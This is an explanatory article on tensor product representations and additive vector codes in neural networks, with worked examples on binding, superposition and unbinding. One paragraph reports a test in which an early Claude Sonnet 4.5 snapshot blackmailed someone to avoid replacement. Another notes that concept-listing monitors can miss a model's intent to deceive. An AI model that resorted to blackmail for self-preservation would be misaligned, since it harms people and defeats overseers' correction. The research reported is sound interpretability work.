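# Tensor product and multilinear representations as alternatives to additive composition in neural networks

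## Background: concept vectors, sums and the binding problem

A tensor product representation encodes a structured object, such as a sentence or an equation, in the numbers inside a neural network. It multiplies a vector for each element by a vector for that element's position and adds the results. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced the scheme in 1990. Much current research on the inner workings of neural networks uses a simpler picture, in which a network represents a situation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept. This picture has been very productive, but a sum records which concepts are present without recording how they are arranged.

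### Activations and directions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. When the network processes an input, each unit produces a number, and the numbers from one layer form a list called an activation vector. A vector of d numbers is also a point in a d-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space. In a large language model, d is usually several thousand. As in two or three dimensions, vectors in this space have lengths and angles between them, and they add entry by entry.

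Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It compares the tokens' vectors in pairs, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds to each token's residual stream a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from other tokens.

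A network encodes a concept as a direction if the activation's component along some fixed vector v increases with how strongly the concept is present. For example, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion, ran the stories back through it, and extracted the activation pattern characteristic of each emotion as its vector. They then gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol and wanted advice. As the dose in the message increased towards a lethal one, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell.

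The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions quite generally. In its additive form it also fixes how several concepts combine. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation as a weighted sum, which in the notation used from here on is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here h is the activation vector, vᵢ is a vector of length 1 for the i-th concept (interpretability researchers usually say "feature"), and aᵢ measures how strongly that concept is present. Most of the aᵢ are zero for any given input. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a small example in which all weights equal 1 and the vectors need not have length 1. The vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is represented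 by their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

As *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out, the hypothesis concerns only how a network represents a concept in its activations. The network may still need many layers of nonlinear computation to work out that a picture contains a dog. The paper also gives a reason to expect the representation to be linear. Networks consist mostly of linear functions with simple nonlinearities in between, so if a concept has a direction, a unit in the next layer can pick it out in one step.

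Several of the field's standard tools use directions. One is the linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's entries plus a constant, which a researcher fits to labelled examples to predict some property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. A good score shows that the information is in the activation, but not that the network uses it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that many properties can be read this way even from networks with random, untrained weights.

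A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them, so its reconstructions are additive by design. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary for the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million ever become active.

Researchers can read activations with probes and autoencoders, but to find out what an activation does, they have to change it. One way is to add a steering vector to the activation while the network runs, to push the network's behaviour in some direction. Anthropic tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Without steering, it did so 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. In a related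 technique, activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and looks at how the output changes. If the answer switches to the one that fits the first input, the information that distinguishes the two inputs passes through that place.

### More concepts than dimensions

At most d vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. If concept vectors had to be orthogonal, a layer with a few thousand units could hold only a few thousand concepts, which seems far too few for a model that writes about almost any subject. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap somewhat.

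Shi and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with three concepts, whose unit vectors lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the activation is h = v₁. To read off a concept, we take the inner product of h with its vector, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. The first concept correctly gives 1, but the other two each give −½ even though they are absent. Researchers call this cross-talk interference. It does no harm here if the next layer replaces negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, because the readings become 1, 0, 0. But when all three concepts are present with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero. The activation is then the same as for an empty input, so later layers cannot distinguish the two inputs.

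Superposition works as long as few concepts are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all active, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the networks began to represent more of them, using directions that were no longer all at right angles.

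Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions are needed to represent m concepts when at most k are present at a time. If a fixed linear probe has to recover the strength of each concept to within a small error, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and nearly that many are necessary. The number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided k stays small. If the readout may be nonlinear, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough.

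### The binding problem

Interference occurs when too many concept vectors share too few dimensions, so adding dimensions reduces it. However, no number of dimensions solves the binding problem, because a sum of concept vectors doesn't record which concepts belong together.

If a sentence is represented by the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" is encoded as the vector for "cats" plus the vector for "chase" plus the vector for "dogs". "Dogs chase cats" has the same sum because addition ignores order. When two inputs have the same activation vector, everything the network computes from that vector is also the same, however many layers follow.

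In Smolensky's terminology, the elements of a structure are its fillers, here "cats", "chase" and "dogs", and the positions they occupy are roles, here subject, verb and object. The two sentences have the same fillers and roles, and differ only in which filler goes with which role. The sum loses this pairing. Representing the pairing is called binding, and the question of how a network can do it is the binding problem.

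The problem is not special to grammar. McCoy and colleagues point to 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and to "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". In vision it concerns attributes and objects: a network that represents a scene by summing "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" cannot tell a red apple and a green pear from a green apple and a red pear. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of this observation back to Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, in 1961. Neuroscientists later took it up as a puzzle about the brain, under the name "superposition catastrophe". (The name is unfortunate, since the catastrophe happens even when every concept has a dimension to itself.)

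Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) turned the matter into a general challenge to connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Their main argument starts from what they call systematicity. Nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts in different arrangements. But in the connectionist models of the time, they argued, the units that carry meaning only excite or inhibit one another, and none is a part of another. Such a model could represent one of the two thoughts but not the other, so it leaves systematicity unexplained. They granted that a network can implement a symbol-manipulating machine, but then the explanation lies in the symbols, and the network is merely the hardware.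 Defenders of connectionism thus had to account for the structure of thought without merely implementing a symbol system. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's 1990 proposal among the early attempts.

Their target was the human mind, but the same question arises for trained networks, where there is now some data. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, gave three language models sentences in which the same participant, such as a doctor, was either acting or acted upon, and appeared either early or late in the sentence. A linear probe on the residual stream recovered the participant's role almost perfectly, even for pairs of participants absent from the probe's training examples. The researchers also tried the probe on a small part of the activation that other work had proposed using to monitor models, because it translates readily into words.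 The probe did worse there than on a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that only lists active concepts will confuse a model that intends to deceive its user with a user who intends to deceive the model, because both cases activate the same concepts.

So the models have information about roles, at least for simple sentences. The problem is describing an activation as a sum of one vector per word. We can't tell from a successful probe what should replace that description, because probes can recover roles from quite different encodings.

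### Products of vectors

One candidate is multiplication. The outer product of two vectors f and r, written f ⊗ r, is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r. For f = (2, 3) and r = (1, 4), the first row is 2 × 1 and 2 × 4, the second row is 3 × 1 and 3 × 4, and the result is

| | r₁ = 1 | r₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ = 2 | 2 | 8 |
| f₂ = 3 | 3 | 12 |

Swapping the vectors gives a different table, with rows (2, 3) and (8, 12), whereas f + r and r + f are both (3, 7). The outer product is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed, so doubling f doubles every entry. An operation that is linear in each of several arguments is called multilinear. In a tensor product representation, f is the vector for a filler and r the vector for its role, and the network adds together the tables for all the filler-role pairs.

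A network can avoid products by giving every pair its own unrelated vector, such as one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object. The encoding is then a plain sum again, and the two sentences come out different. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, because they would need a very large number of vectors. That objection alone looks weak for simple roles, since 50,000 words and ten roles make half a million pairs, fewer than the entries in some existing dictionaries. Longer sentences require far more vectors. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" yields the same set of agents, patients and verbs as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Telling these apart takes vectors for roles such as "agent of loving Mary", and soon there are about as many vectors as sentences. Their second objection applies even to short sentences. If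 the vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have nothing in common, a network's ability to represent one gives no reason to expect that it can represent the other.

Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. If the features are pairs, a sum over pairs is linear in them, even when each pair's vector is itself a product. This leaves open whether structured content needs products of vectors and, if it does, how much of the linear account remains.

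## What sums of vectors can and cannot represent

Suppose a network assigns an arbitrary vector v(f, r) to each filler–role pair and encodes a structure by adding the vectors of its pairs. It then encodes "cats chase dogs" as v(cats, subject) + v(chase, verb) + v(dogs, object). This covers both plain sums of word vectors, where v does not depend on the role, and tensor product representations, where v(f, r) is the outer product f ⊗ r. In this setting, we can identify exactly which part of v binds fillers to roles.

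### The interaction term

We can split v into four parts:

v(f, r) = μ + α(f) + β(r) + γ(f, r)

Here μ is the average of v(f, r) over all filler-role pairs. The filler part α(f) is the average of v(f, r) over all roles, minus μ. The role part β(r) is the average over all fillers, minus μ. The interaction term γ(f, r) is whatever remains, so v can always be split this way.

Now subtract the encoding of "dogs chase cats" from the encoding of "cats chase dogs". The verb drops out, which leaves

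v(cats, subject) + v(dogs, object) − v(dogs, subject) − v(cats, object)

Each of the four terms contains μ, twice with a plus and twice with a minus, so μ cancels. The filler parts cancel because cats and dogs each occur once with either sign, and the role parts cancel for the same reason. The difference between the two sentences is therefore

γ(cats, subject) + γ(dogs, object) − γ(dogs, subject) − γ(cats, object)

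All the information about binding is in the interaction term γ. If γ is zero everywhere, the two encodings are identical, and so are the encodings of any other rearrangement of the same fillers over the same roles. Otherwise, at least one swap changes the encoding.

For example, let one entry of the activation vector have these (invented) values for the four pairs:

| | subject | object |
|---|---|---|
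| cats | 8 | 2 |
| dogs | 3 | 3 |

If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives 8 + 3 = 11 and "dogs chase cats" gives 3 + 2 = 5. The average μ is 4, the filler parts are +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the role parts are +1.5 for subject and −1.5 for object. With these parts alone, the table entries would be 6.5 for cats as subject and 3.5 as object, and 4.5 for dogs as subject and 1.5 as object, so both sentences would sum to 8.

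This argument does not show that a network has to multiply anything, because the interaction term may be an arbitrary table. An atomic pair encoding, which gives every pair its own unrelated vector, has such a table and binds fillers to roles perfectly well. The proof applies equally to a tensor product representation, but there the table is far more regular. Its entries are γ(f, r) = (f − f̄) ⊗ (r − r̄), where f̄ and r̄ are the average filler and role vectors, so 50,000 filler vectors and ten role vectors determine all 500,000 entries.

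In what follows, an additive code is one without an interaction term, although some schemes called additive have one. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss one such scheme, which encodes an ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, with a fixed matrix for each position. Swapping x and y changes the encoding by (A − B)(x − y), so the scheme can bind as long as the matrices differ enough. A sparse autoencoder trained on such encodings would probably find two vectors for every concept, one for each position, which they call echo features.

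### Analogies between words

An advantage of additive codes is that a shift learned in one case also applies in others. This is because, when γ is zero, changing one factor shifts the vector by the same amount whatever the other factor is.

The famous illustration comes from word vectors. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained simple networks to predict words from their neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and kept the vectors that the networks had learned for each word. They cite an earlier finding that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands closest to "queen". If we treat rank and gender as the two factors, this analogy is exact when king + woman − man − queen = 0. That is the same four-term expression as in the swap of cats and dogs. Analogies work to the extent that the interaction term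 is absent, and binding works only where it is present. (Analogies between whole sentences are compatible with binding: in any sum over filler–role pairs, replacing the subject adds the same vector whatever the object is.)

Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of this kind, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and counted an answer as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. In their comparison on equal training data, the best all-round method answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammatical ones correctly. But the search for the nearest word excluded the three words in the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, included them and found that the nearest word was almost always one of the three. In 93% of cases it was the word to which the offset had been added, which would be "woman"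 in king − man + woman.

Linzen also tried baselines that don't add the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of the third word solved 70% of the plurals, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Subtracting the offset still solved 45%. If the offsets are consistent, reversing the questions should make no difference, but it cut accuracy on American cities and their states from 69% to 17%. The offset method beat the baselines in every category, so the vectors have some additive structure. However, *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the offsets of the tested pairs are not similar enough to support the arithmetic.

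### Phrases

The sum of word vectors might represent the meaning of a phrase. *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2008) compared addition with multiplication, using vectors that recorded how often each word occurs near each of 2,000 common words. The test used short sentences in which the subject determines the sense of the verb. For example, "glowed" is similar to "burned" when the subject is a fire, but to "beamed" when the subject is a face. Forty-nine people rated the similarity of pairs of such sentences, and Mitchell and Lapata correlated the ratings with the similarity of the composed vectors.

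Addition did very badly, with a correlation of 0.04, lower than the 0.08 from ignoring the subject altogether. Its average similarity was 0.59 for both the right sense and the wrong one. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry gave a correlation of 0.17. A weighted mixture of sum and product gave 0.19, not significantly better than the product alone. The task was hard for people too, since the correlation between one person's ratings and everyone else's was only 0.40.

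Mitchell and Lapata (2010) then collected ratings from 204 people for three types of phrase, and the result turned out to depend on the word vectors. They repeated the comparison with topic vectors, whose 100 entries reflect how strongly a word is associated with each of 100 automatically extracted topics. These are the correlations with the human ratings:

| Word vectors | Composition | Adjective–noun | Noun–noun | Verb–object |
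|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Sum | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Co-occurrence | Entry-by-entry product | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Co-occurrence | Outer product | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Topics | Sum | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Topics | Entry-by-entry product | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Topics | Outer product | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| (Agreement between people) | | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Mitchell and Lapata attribute the reversal to sparsity. Most entries of a topic vector are zero, and a zero in either word's vector makes the corresponding entry of the product zero.

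Neither study is evidence about binding. The entry-by-entry product is the same in either order, so the best-performing method in the 2008 study confuses "cats chase dogs" with "dogs chase cats", just as the sum does. The outer product in the table depends on order, but it multiplies one word by another, not a word by its role. Mitchell and Lapata separate the two problems and argue that binding an adjective to a noun so that both can be recovered later is not enough to model how their meanings interact. The results do support the claim that a sum can approximate the similarity of short phrases fairly well, given suitable word vectors.

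### Ideal words

Modern encoders produce one vector for a whole phrase and could combine its words in any way. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, asked how close the result is to a sum. They studied CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. For a grid of phrases such as "a blue bike" and "a red house", they computed the closest additive approximation, which requires only averaging. The vector for "blue" is the average over all the blue phrases minus the overall average, or α in the notation above. They call these vectors ideal words because they differ from the vectors CLIP gives to the actual words.

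On a set of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object, Trager and colleagues replaced 28,175 vectors for attribute–object pairs with 360 ideal words. The share of images for which CLIP got both labels right rose from 7.7% to 11.5%, but on a second set it fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. So dropping the interaction term lowers accuracy only slightly here, and sometimes raises it. It does lose some meaning, as an image generator guided by CLIP shows. When the generator was given the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" affected the meaning of "green", whereas when it was given the sum of the ideal words, it drew a house that was green in colour.

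Trager and colleagues also prove a condition under which the sum is exact. CLIP's training treats the inner product of a text vector and an image vector as the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant. If the text vector is the sum of a colour part and an object part, the inner product is also a sum, so the probability is the product of a colour factor and an object factor. Colour and object are then independent given the image. The converse holds if the image vectors span the whole space.

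This assumption is reasonable for a picture of one object, but it fails for a picture of a red apple and a green pear, where "red" should go with "apple" and "green" with "pear". If the text vectors are additive, the scores for "red apple" and "green pear" have the same total as the scores for "green apple" and "red pear" for any picture. An additive CLIP therefore could not score both correct phrases above both wrong ones, and the real CLIP often makes such mistakes.

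### Storing independent factors

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for additive codes. They trained transformers on data from artificial processes for which they could calculate in advance what an ideal predictor must track.

Each process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at every step. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best keep a probability for each hidden state and update it as symbols arrive. Suppose two such processes, or factors, run side by side, each with two hidden states. The first factor is in its first state with probability 0.8, and the second factor is in its first state with probability 0.5. If the factors are independent, the four combinations of states have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which is the outer product of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). Four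 probabilities that sum to 1 can vary in three dimensions, but as long as the factors stay independent, one probability per factor determines all four, so two dimensions are enough.

Specifying a probability distribution over a factor's dₙ hidden states takes dₙ − 1 numbers, because the probabilities sum to 1. A joint code for N factors needs (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions. A factored code gives each factor its own orthogonal subspace and needs only Σ(dₙ − 1) dimensions. For five three-state factors, the joint code needs 242 dimensions and the factored code needs 10.

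The factored code loses nothing if the probabilities stay independent after every observation, and Shai and colleagues show when they do. On seeing a token, the observer multiplies the vector of probabilities by a matrix for that token and rescales the result. If that matrix is itself a tensor product of one matrix per factor, then

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂

where ηₙ holds the probabilities for factor n and Tₙ is its part of the matrix. Each part acts on its own factor only, so a product stays a product. Factors may even influence one another, provided that they are independent once the observer has seen the tokens.

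A factored code, which has one part per factor, loses information when the factors are not independent. Suppose we know that two binary factors are in the same state, but both states are equally likely. The four combinations then have probabilities 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. Each factor alone has probability 0.5 of being in either state, as it would if the factors were independent and every combination had probability 0.25, so the code cannot distinguish the two cases.

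Shai and colleagues combined five factors, each with a three-dimensional state. At every step they merged the five emitted symbols into one of 432 tokens, and nothing about a token showed which symbols it stood for. The main model was a four-layer transformer with 120 dimensions, and larger versions had up to 480, more than enough for the joint code. Accounting for 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions at the start of training and 11 at the end. By this measure, the factored code would need 10 dimensions and the joint code 135.

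A linear map could recover the state of every factor from the activations. The researchers varied one factor at a time to check whether the subspaces were orthogonal. The five factors' subspaces had dimensions that added up to 14, but together they spanned 12, so they overlapped only slightly. Another model, trained on a chain of factors in which each depended on those before it, also settled at about 10 dimensions.

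The researchers then broke the independence by replacing some tokens with random ones. Because the observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, the probabilities for different factors become correlated. At every noise level, the transformers still dropped to using about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they slowly expanded. Shai and colleagues see this as a built-in bias toward factoring. Alternatively, the separate factors may explain most of what is predictable, and training may pick up the correlations later because they matter less. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, showed the same tendency less sharply. One with 32 dimensions used about 10 of them, and one with 64 used about 16.

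These results are not evidence against tensor product representations. The joint code, which the transformers did not use, multiplies the contents of all the factors together, so its size grows exponentially with the number of factors. Smolensky's scheme multiplies each filler only by its own role and adds the products, so its size grows in proportion to the number of roles. The factored code is itself a sum over filler–role pairs, with "factor 3" as a role and the state of factor 3 as its filler. If the same filler vectors can appear in several factors and each factor has its own subspace, the code has an interaction term and binds fillers to roles. The experiments did not test whether a transformer reuses filler vectors across factors.

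### An argument that additive structure is necessary

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that, under certain conditions, only an additive code allows an image model to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. This ability is desirable because training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of objects and attributes.

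Suppose an image is described by k concepts with two values each, such as large or small and red or blue. A fixed encoder turns each of the 2ᵏ combinations into a vector, and a linear readout learns to predict every concept from some of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues impose three conditions. The readout must be able to give every combination of answers (divisibility). After training on any permitted selection, it must predict all the other combinations correctly (transferability). Its probabilities must also be the same whichever permitted selection it was trained on (stability). Their proof covers selections of just over half of all combinations, and selections of only k + 1, made up of a starting combination and the k others that differ from it in one concept.

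With the usual loss function, gradient descent on separable data approaches the readout with the widest margin between the two values of a concept. Only the examples closest to the boundary determine that readout, so it stays the same whichever examples we choose only if all of them are equally close. The score for "red" then depends only on whether the image is red. From this, Uselis and colleagues show that switching from blue to red shifts the vector by a fixed amount in the readout's direction for colour. The shift does not affect the score for size, so it is orthogonal to the direction for size. The vector for an image is therefore a sum of one part per concept. Changes in different concepts are orthogonal, so k concepts require at least k dimensions.

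Real models satisfy this only in part. Uselis and colleagues tested three families of image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly additive code, the models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. On the cosine scale, where 0 means a right angle, changes in different concepts averaged about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder. Models with more additive codes were also better at recognising concepts in unseen combinations, although this correlation doesn't show that additivity was the cause. The stability condition is also very strict, and the researchers call it an idealisation.

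Whether this conflicts with the claim that binding needs an interaction term depends on what we count as a concept. Uselis and colleagues introduce their problem with two pictures, one of a cat on a person and the other of a person on a cat. If the concepts are "contains a cat" and "contains a person", both pictures have the same description. An additive code for these concepts correctly represents that each picture contains a person, but not which of the two is on top. The paper notes that a list of concepts leaves out how attributes bind to objects and how objects relate in space.

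Suppose instead that the concepts are "what is on top" and "what is underneath", each with the values cat and person. The theorem then requires binding. Changing the top from cat to person must shift the vector at right angles to the shift produced by the same change underneath, so the two shifts cannot be equal, and swapping the cat and the person changes the encoding. In terms of fillers and roles, this difference is an interaction term. The theorem places no other constraint on how the vectors for a cat on top and a cat underneath are related, so the interaction term could be an arbitrary table or a product.

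### When a sum is enough

An additive code suffices if no filler can occupy more than one role, because then fillers can't swap roles. A colour can't take the place of a shape, so "red" plus "square" fully describes a single object. Similarly, the English sentences "He saw her" and "She saw him" contain different pronouns, so the sums of their word vectors differ.

A sum of vectors also suffices when the arrangement of the parts doesn't affect the task. Mitchell and Lapata point out that vector addition's earlier successes came in tasks like grading essays and indexing documents, where the gist matters more than the meaning of each sentence. When a network has to represent uncertain beliefs about several variables, a sum with one part per variable is enough if the variables are independent given what the network has observed.

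Outside these cases, a sum can still work if it adds vectors for filler–role pairs and includes an interaction term between filler and role. A table with an unrelated vector for each pair is enough for a few roles and a fixed vocabulary, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to such tables applies once a new word appears. A network that learns an entry for "wug" as subject from "the wug slept" still has no entry for "wug" as object. If it instead computes each pair's vector from a word vector and a role vector, it can encode "the dog chased the wug" the first time that sentence appears.

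## Tensor product representations step by step

A tensor product representation (TPR) encodes each filler-role pair as the outer product of the filler vector and the role vector. Smolensky outlined the scheme in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) and gave the full definitions and proofs in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). The work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to connectionism.

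### Building a representation

We start by choosing a role scheme, which turns each structure into a set of filler–role pairs. The obvious roles for a string of letters are positions, so "aba" consists of a in position 1, b in position 2 and a in position 3. Roles can also be contexts. An early network by Rumelhart and McClelland learned the past tense of English verbs, and in effect it gave the vowel in "weed" the role "between w and d". This suits the task because the sound of a regular past-tense ending depends on the verb's last sound, not on how many sounds come before it. But contexts can lose information. The strings "aaa" and "aaaa" contain the same pairs: an a at the start with another after it, an a between two others, and an a at the end with another before it.

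Next we choose a vector for every filler and every role. The TPR of a structure is the sum of the outer products of its pairs:

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … = Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ

Here rᵢ is the vector for role i, fᵢ is the vector for its filler, and fᵢrᵢᵀ is the same as fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ. If filler vectors have d entries and role vectors have n, then T is a d × n matrix no matter how many pairs it holds, and a network can store it in d × n units.

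For example, let the role vectors be r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1), and let the fillers be a = (1, 2) and b = (3, −1). The two possible arrangements are:

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| a in role 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| b in role 2 | (3, 3) | (−1, −1) |
| **Sum** | **(4, 3)** | **(1, −1)** |
| b in role 1 | (3, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| a in role 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Sum** | **(4, 1)** | **(1, 2)** |

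The sums differ by a table with rows (0, 2) and (0, −3), which is (a − b) ⊗ (r₁ − r₂). The difference always has this form, so swapping two different fillers changes T whenever their roles have different vectors.

### Unbinding

To recover the filler of role j, we need an unbinding vector uⱼ whose inner product with rⱼ is 1 and whose inner product with every other role vector is 0. In symbols, rᵢ·uⱼ = δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying T by uⱼ removes every term but one:

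T uⱼ = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ·uⱼ) = fⱼ

In the example, u₁ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (0, 1). We multiply the first arrangement by u₁ by taking the inner product of u₁ with each row of T. This gives 4 − 3 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 2, the entries of a. Multiplying by u₂ gives 3 and −1, the entries of b.

We can also look up the role of a known filler, such as a. The vector (1/7, 3/7) has inner product 1 with a and 0 with b. Adding 1/7 of the top row to 3/7 of the bottom row gives (1, 0), the vector for role 1. If a filler occupies several roles, the result is the sum of their vectors.

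Smolensky proves that unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For arbitrary fillers, this condition is also necessary. Suppose the role vectors are dependent, so that Σ cᵢrᵢ = 0 for some weights cᵢ that are not all zero. Take any nonzero vector f and let the filler of role i be cᵢf. Then

T = Σ cᵢf rᵢᵀ = f (Σ cᵢrᵢ)ᵀ = 0

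But T is also zero when every filler is the zero vector, so no procedure can recover the fillers from T. Since at most n vectors can be independent in n dimensions, exact unbinding works for at most n roles.

Telling arrangements apart is easier than exact unbinding. If the role vectors are the single numbers 1 and 2, which are linearly dependent, the two arrangements become a + 2b = (7, 0) and b + 2a = (5, 3), which still differ. If a and b are the only fillers, a nonlinear readout can recover which filler is in which role. A linear readout cannot, because the structures aa, ba, ab and bb lie in that order at equal steps along a line, so the filler of role 1 alternates between a and b.

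### Local and distributed patterns

Several older network designs are TPRs with particular choices of vectors. In a purely local TPR, every filler vector and every role vector has a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so each filler-role pair has its own unit. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce English, received its input in this form, with seven letter positions and one unit per letter in each. The vectors for different pairs share no active units, so multiplying fillers by roles gives the same result as an atomic pair encoding.

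In a semi-local TPR, the role vectors are one-hot but the filler vectors are not. Each column of T then holds the filler of one role, like a register in a computer. In a letter-recognition network by McClelland and Rumelhart, the columns were four pools of units, one for each letter position in a word. Each pool represented its letter by a pattern of line segments. Similar letters had similar patterns only when they were in the same position.

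In a fully distributed TPR, fillers and roles are both patterns over many units, and pairs can resemble one another in both respects. The inner product of two pairs is

(f ⊗ r)·(f′ ⊗ r′) = (f·f′)(r·r′)

The vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are therefore as similar as their role vectors, and what a network learns about one can carry over to the other. In the semi-local case, r·r′ is zero, so nothing carries over in this way.

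If the role vectors are independent, an invertible matrix converts a fully distributed TPR into a semi-local one. In the example, multiplying T by the matrix with columns u₁ and u₂ puts a in the first column and b in the second. A network that processes the table linearly can therefore compute the same things from either version. But Smolensky notes that the choice matters for nonlinear processing, learning and the effects of damage.

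Similar roles also make unbinding more sensitive to errors in T. The role vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are linearly independent, but their unbinding vectors are (1, −100) and (0, 100), which can magnify a small error a hundredfold.

### Crosstalk and graceful saturation

Four registers can store four letters perfectly but cannot store a fifth. With a fully distributed TPR, we can keep adding pairs to the same table, and the readings gradually become less accurate. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation.

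To measure the error, he considers a simpler kind of unbinding that multiplies T by the role vector rⱼ itself. If the role vectors are orthogonal, this gives the right filler up to a scale factor. Otherwise the other fillers leak in. Relative to the correct filler, the filler of role i appears with weight

(rᵢ·rⱼ) / ‖rⱼ‖²

where ‖rⱼ‖ is the length of rⱼ. In the example, T r₁ = (4, 1) = a + b, so b intrudes at full strength. T r₂ = (7, 0) = a + 2b, so a intrudes at half the strength of b.

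Random role vectors do much better in high dimensions because they are nearly orthogonal. For random unit vectors with n entries, Smolensky finds that the average size of the intrusion from one role into another is about √(2/(π(n − 1))), which is 0.08 for 101 entries. If all the intrusions added up in the same direction, they would equal the correct filler in strength at about 13 role-filler pairs.

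He describes this estimate as very conservative, because intrusions can be positive or negative and partly cancel. For k pairs whose fillers have equal length, the root-mean-square error is √((k − 1)/n) times that length, or 0.34 times for 13 pairs. Exact unbinding is also still possible with up to 101 roles, because random vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent as long as they don't outnumber the dimensions.

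### Products within pairs, sums across pairs

When we describe an encoding as a TPR, we make two claims. First, binding is multiplicative. The vector for a filler-role pair is the product of a filler vector and a role vector, and neither vector changes with the other member of the pair. Second, aggregation is additive. The encoding of a structure is the sum of the vectors for its pairs, so no part of it depends on two pairs jointly.

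Additive aggregation has a cost. Take the strings ax, ay, bx and by, with positions as roles. The strings ax and by together contain the same four pairs as ay and bx together, so

T(ax) + T(by) = T(ay) + T(bx)

A linear readout must give both sides the same total, so it cannot output 1 for both ax and by and 0 for both ay and bx, whatever vectors we choose for the letters and positions.

Because of the same equation, a network that stores two strings at once by adding their TPRs cannot distinguish "ax and by" from "ay and bx". This is the binding problem again, with whole strings in place of words. Contextual roles help, since "a before x" and "b before y" are different pairs from "a before y" and "b before x". A more general solution is to treat each string as a filler and give it its own role.

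### Trees and the cost of depth

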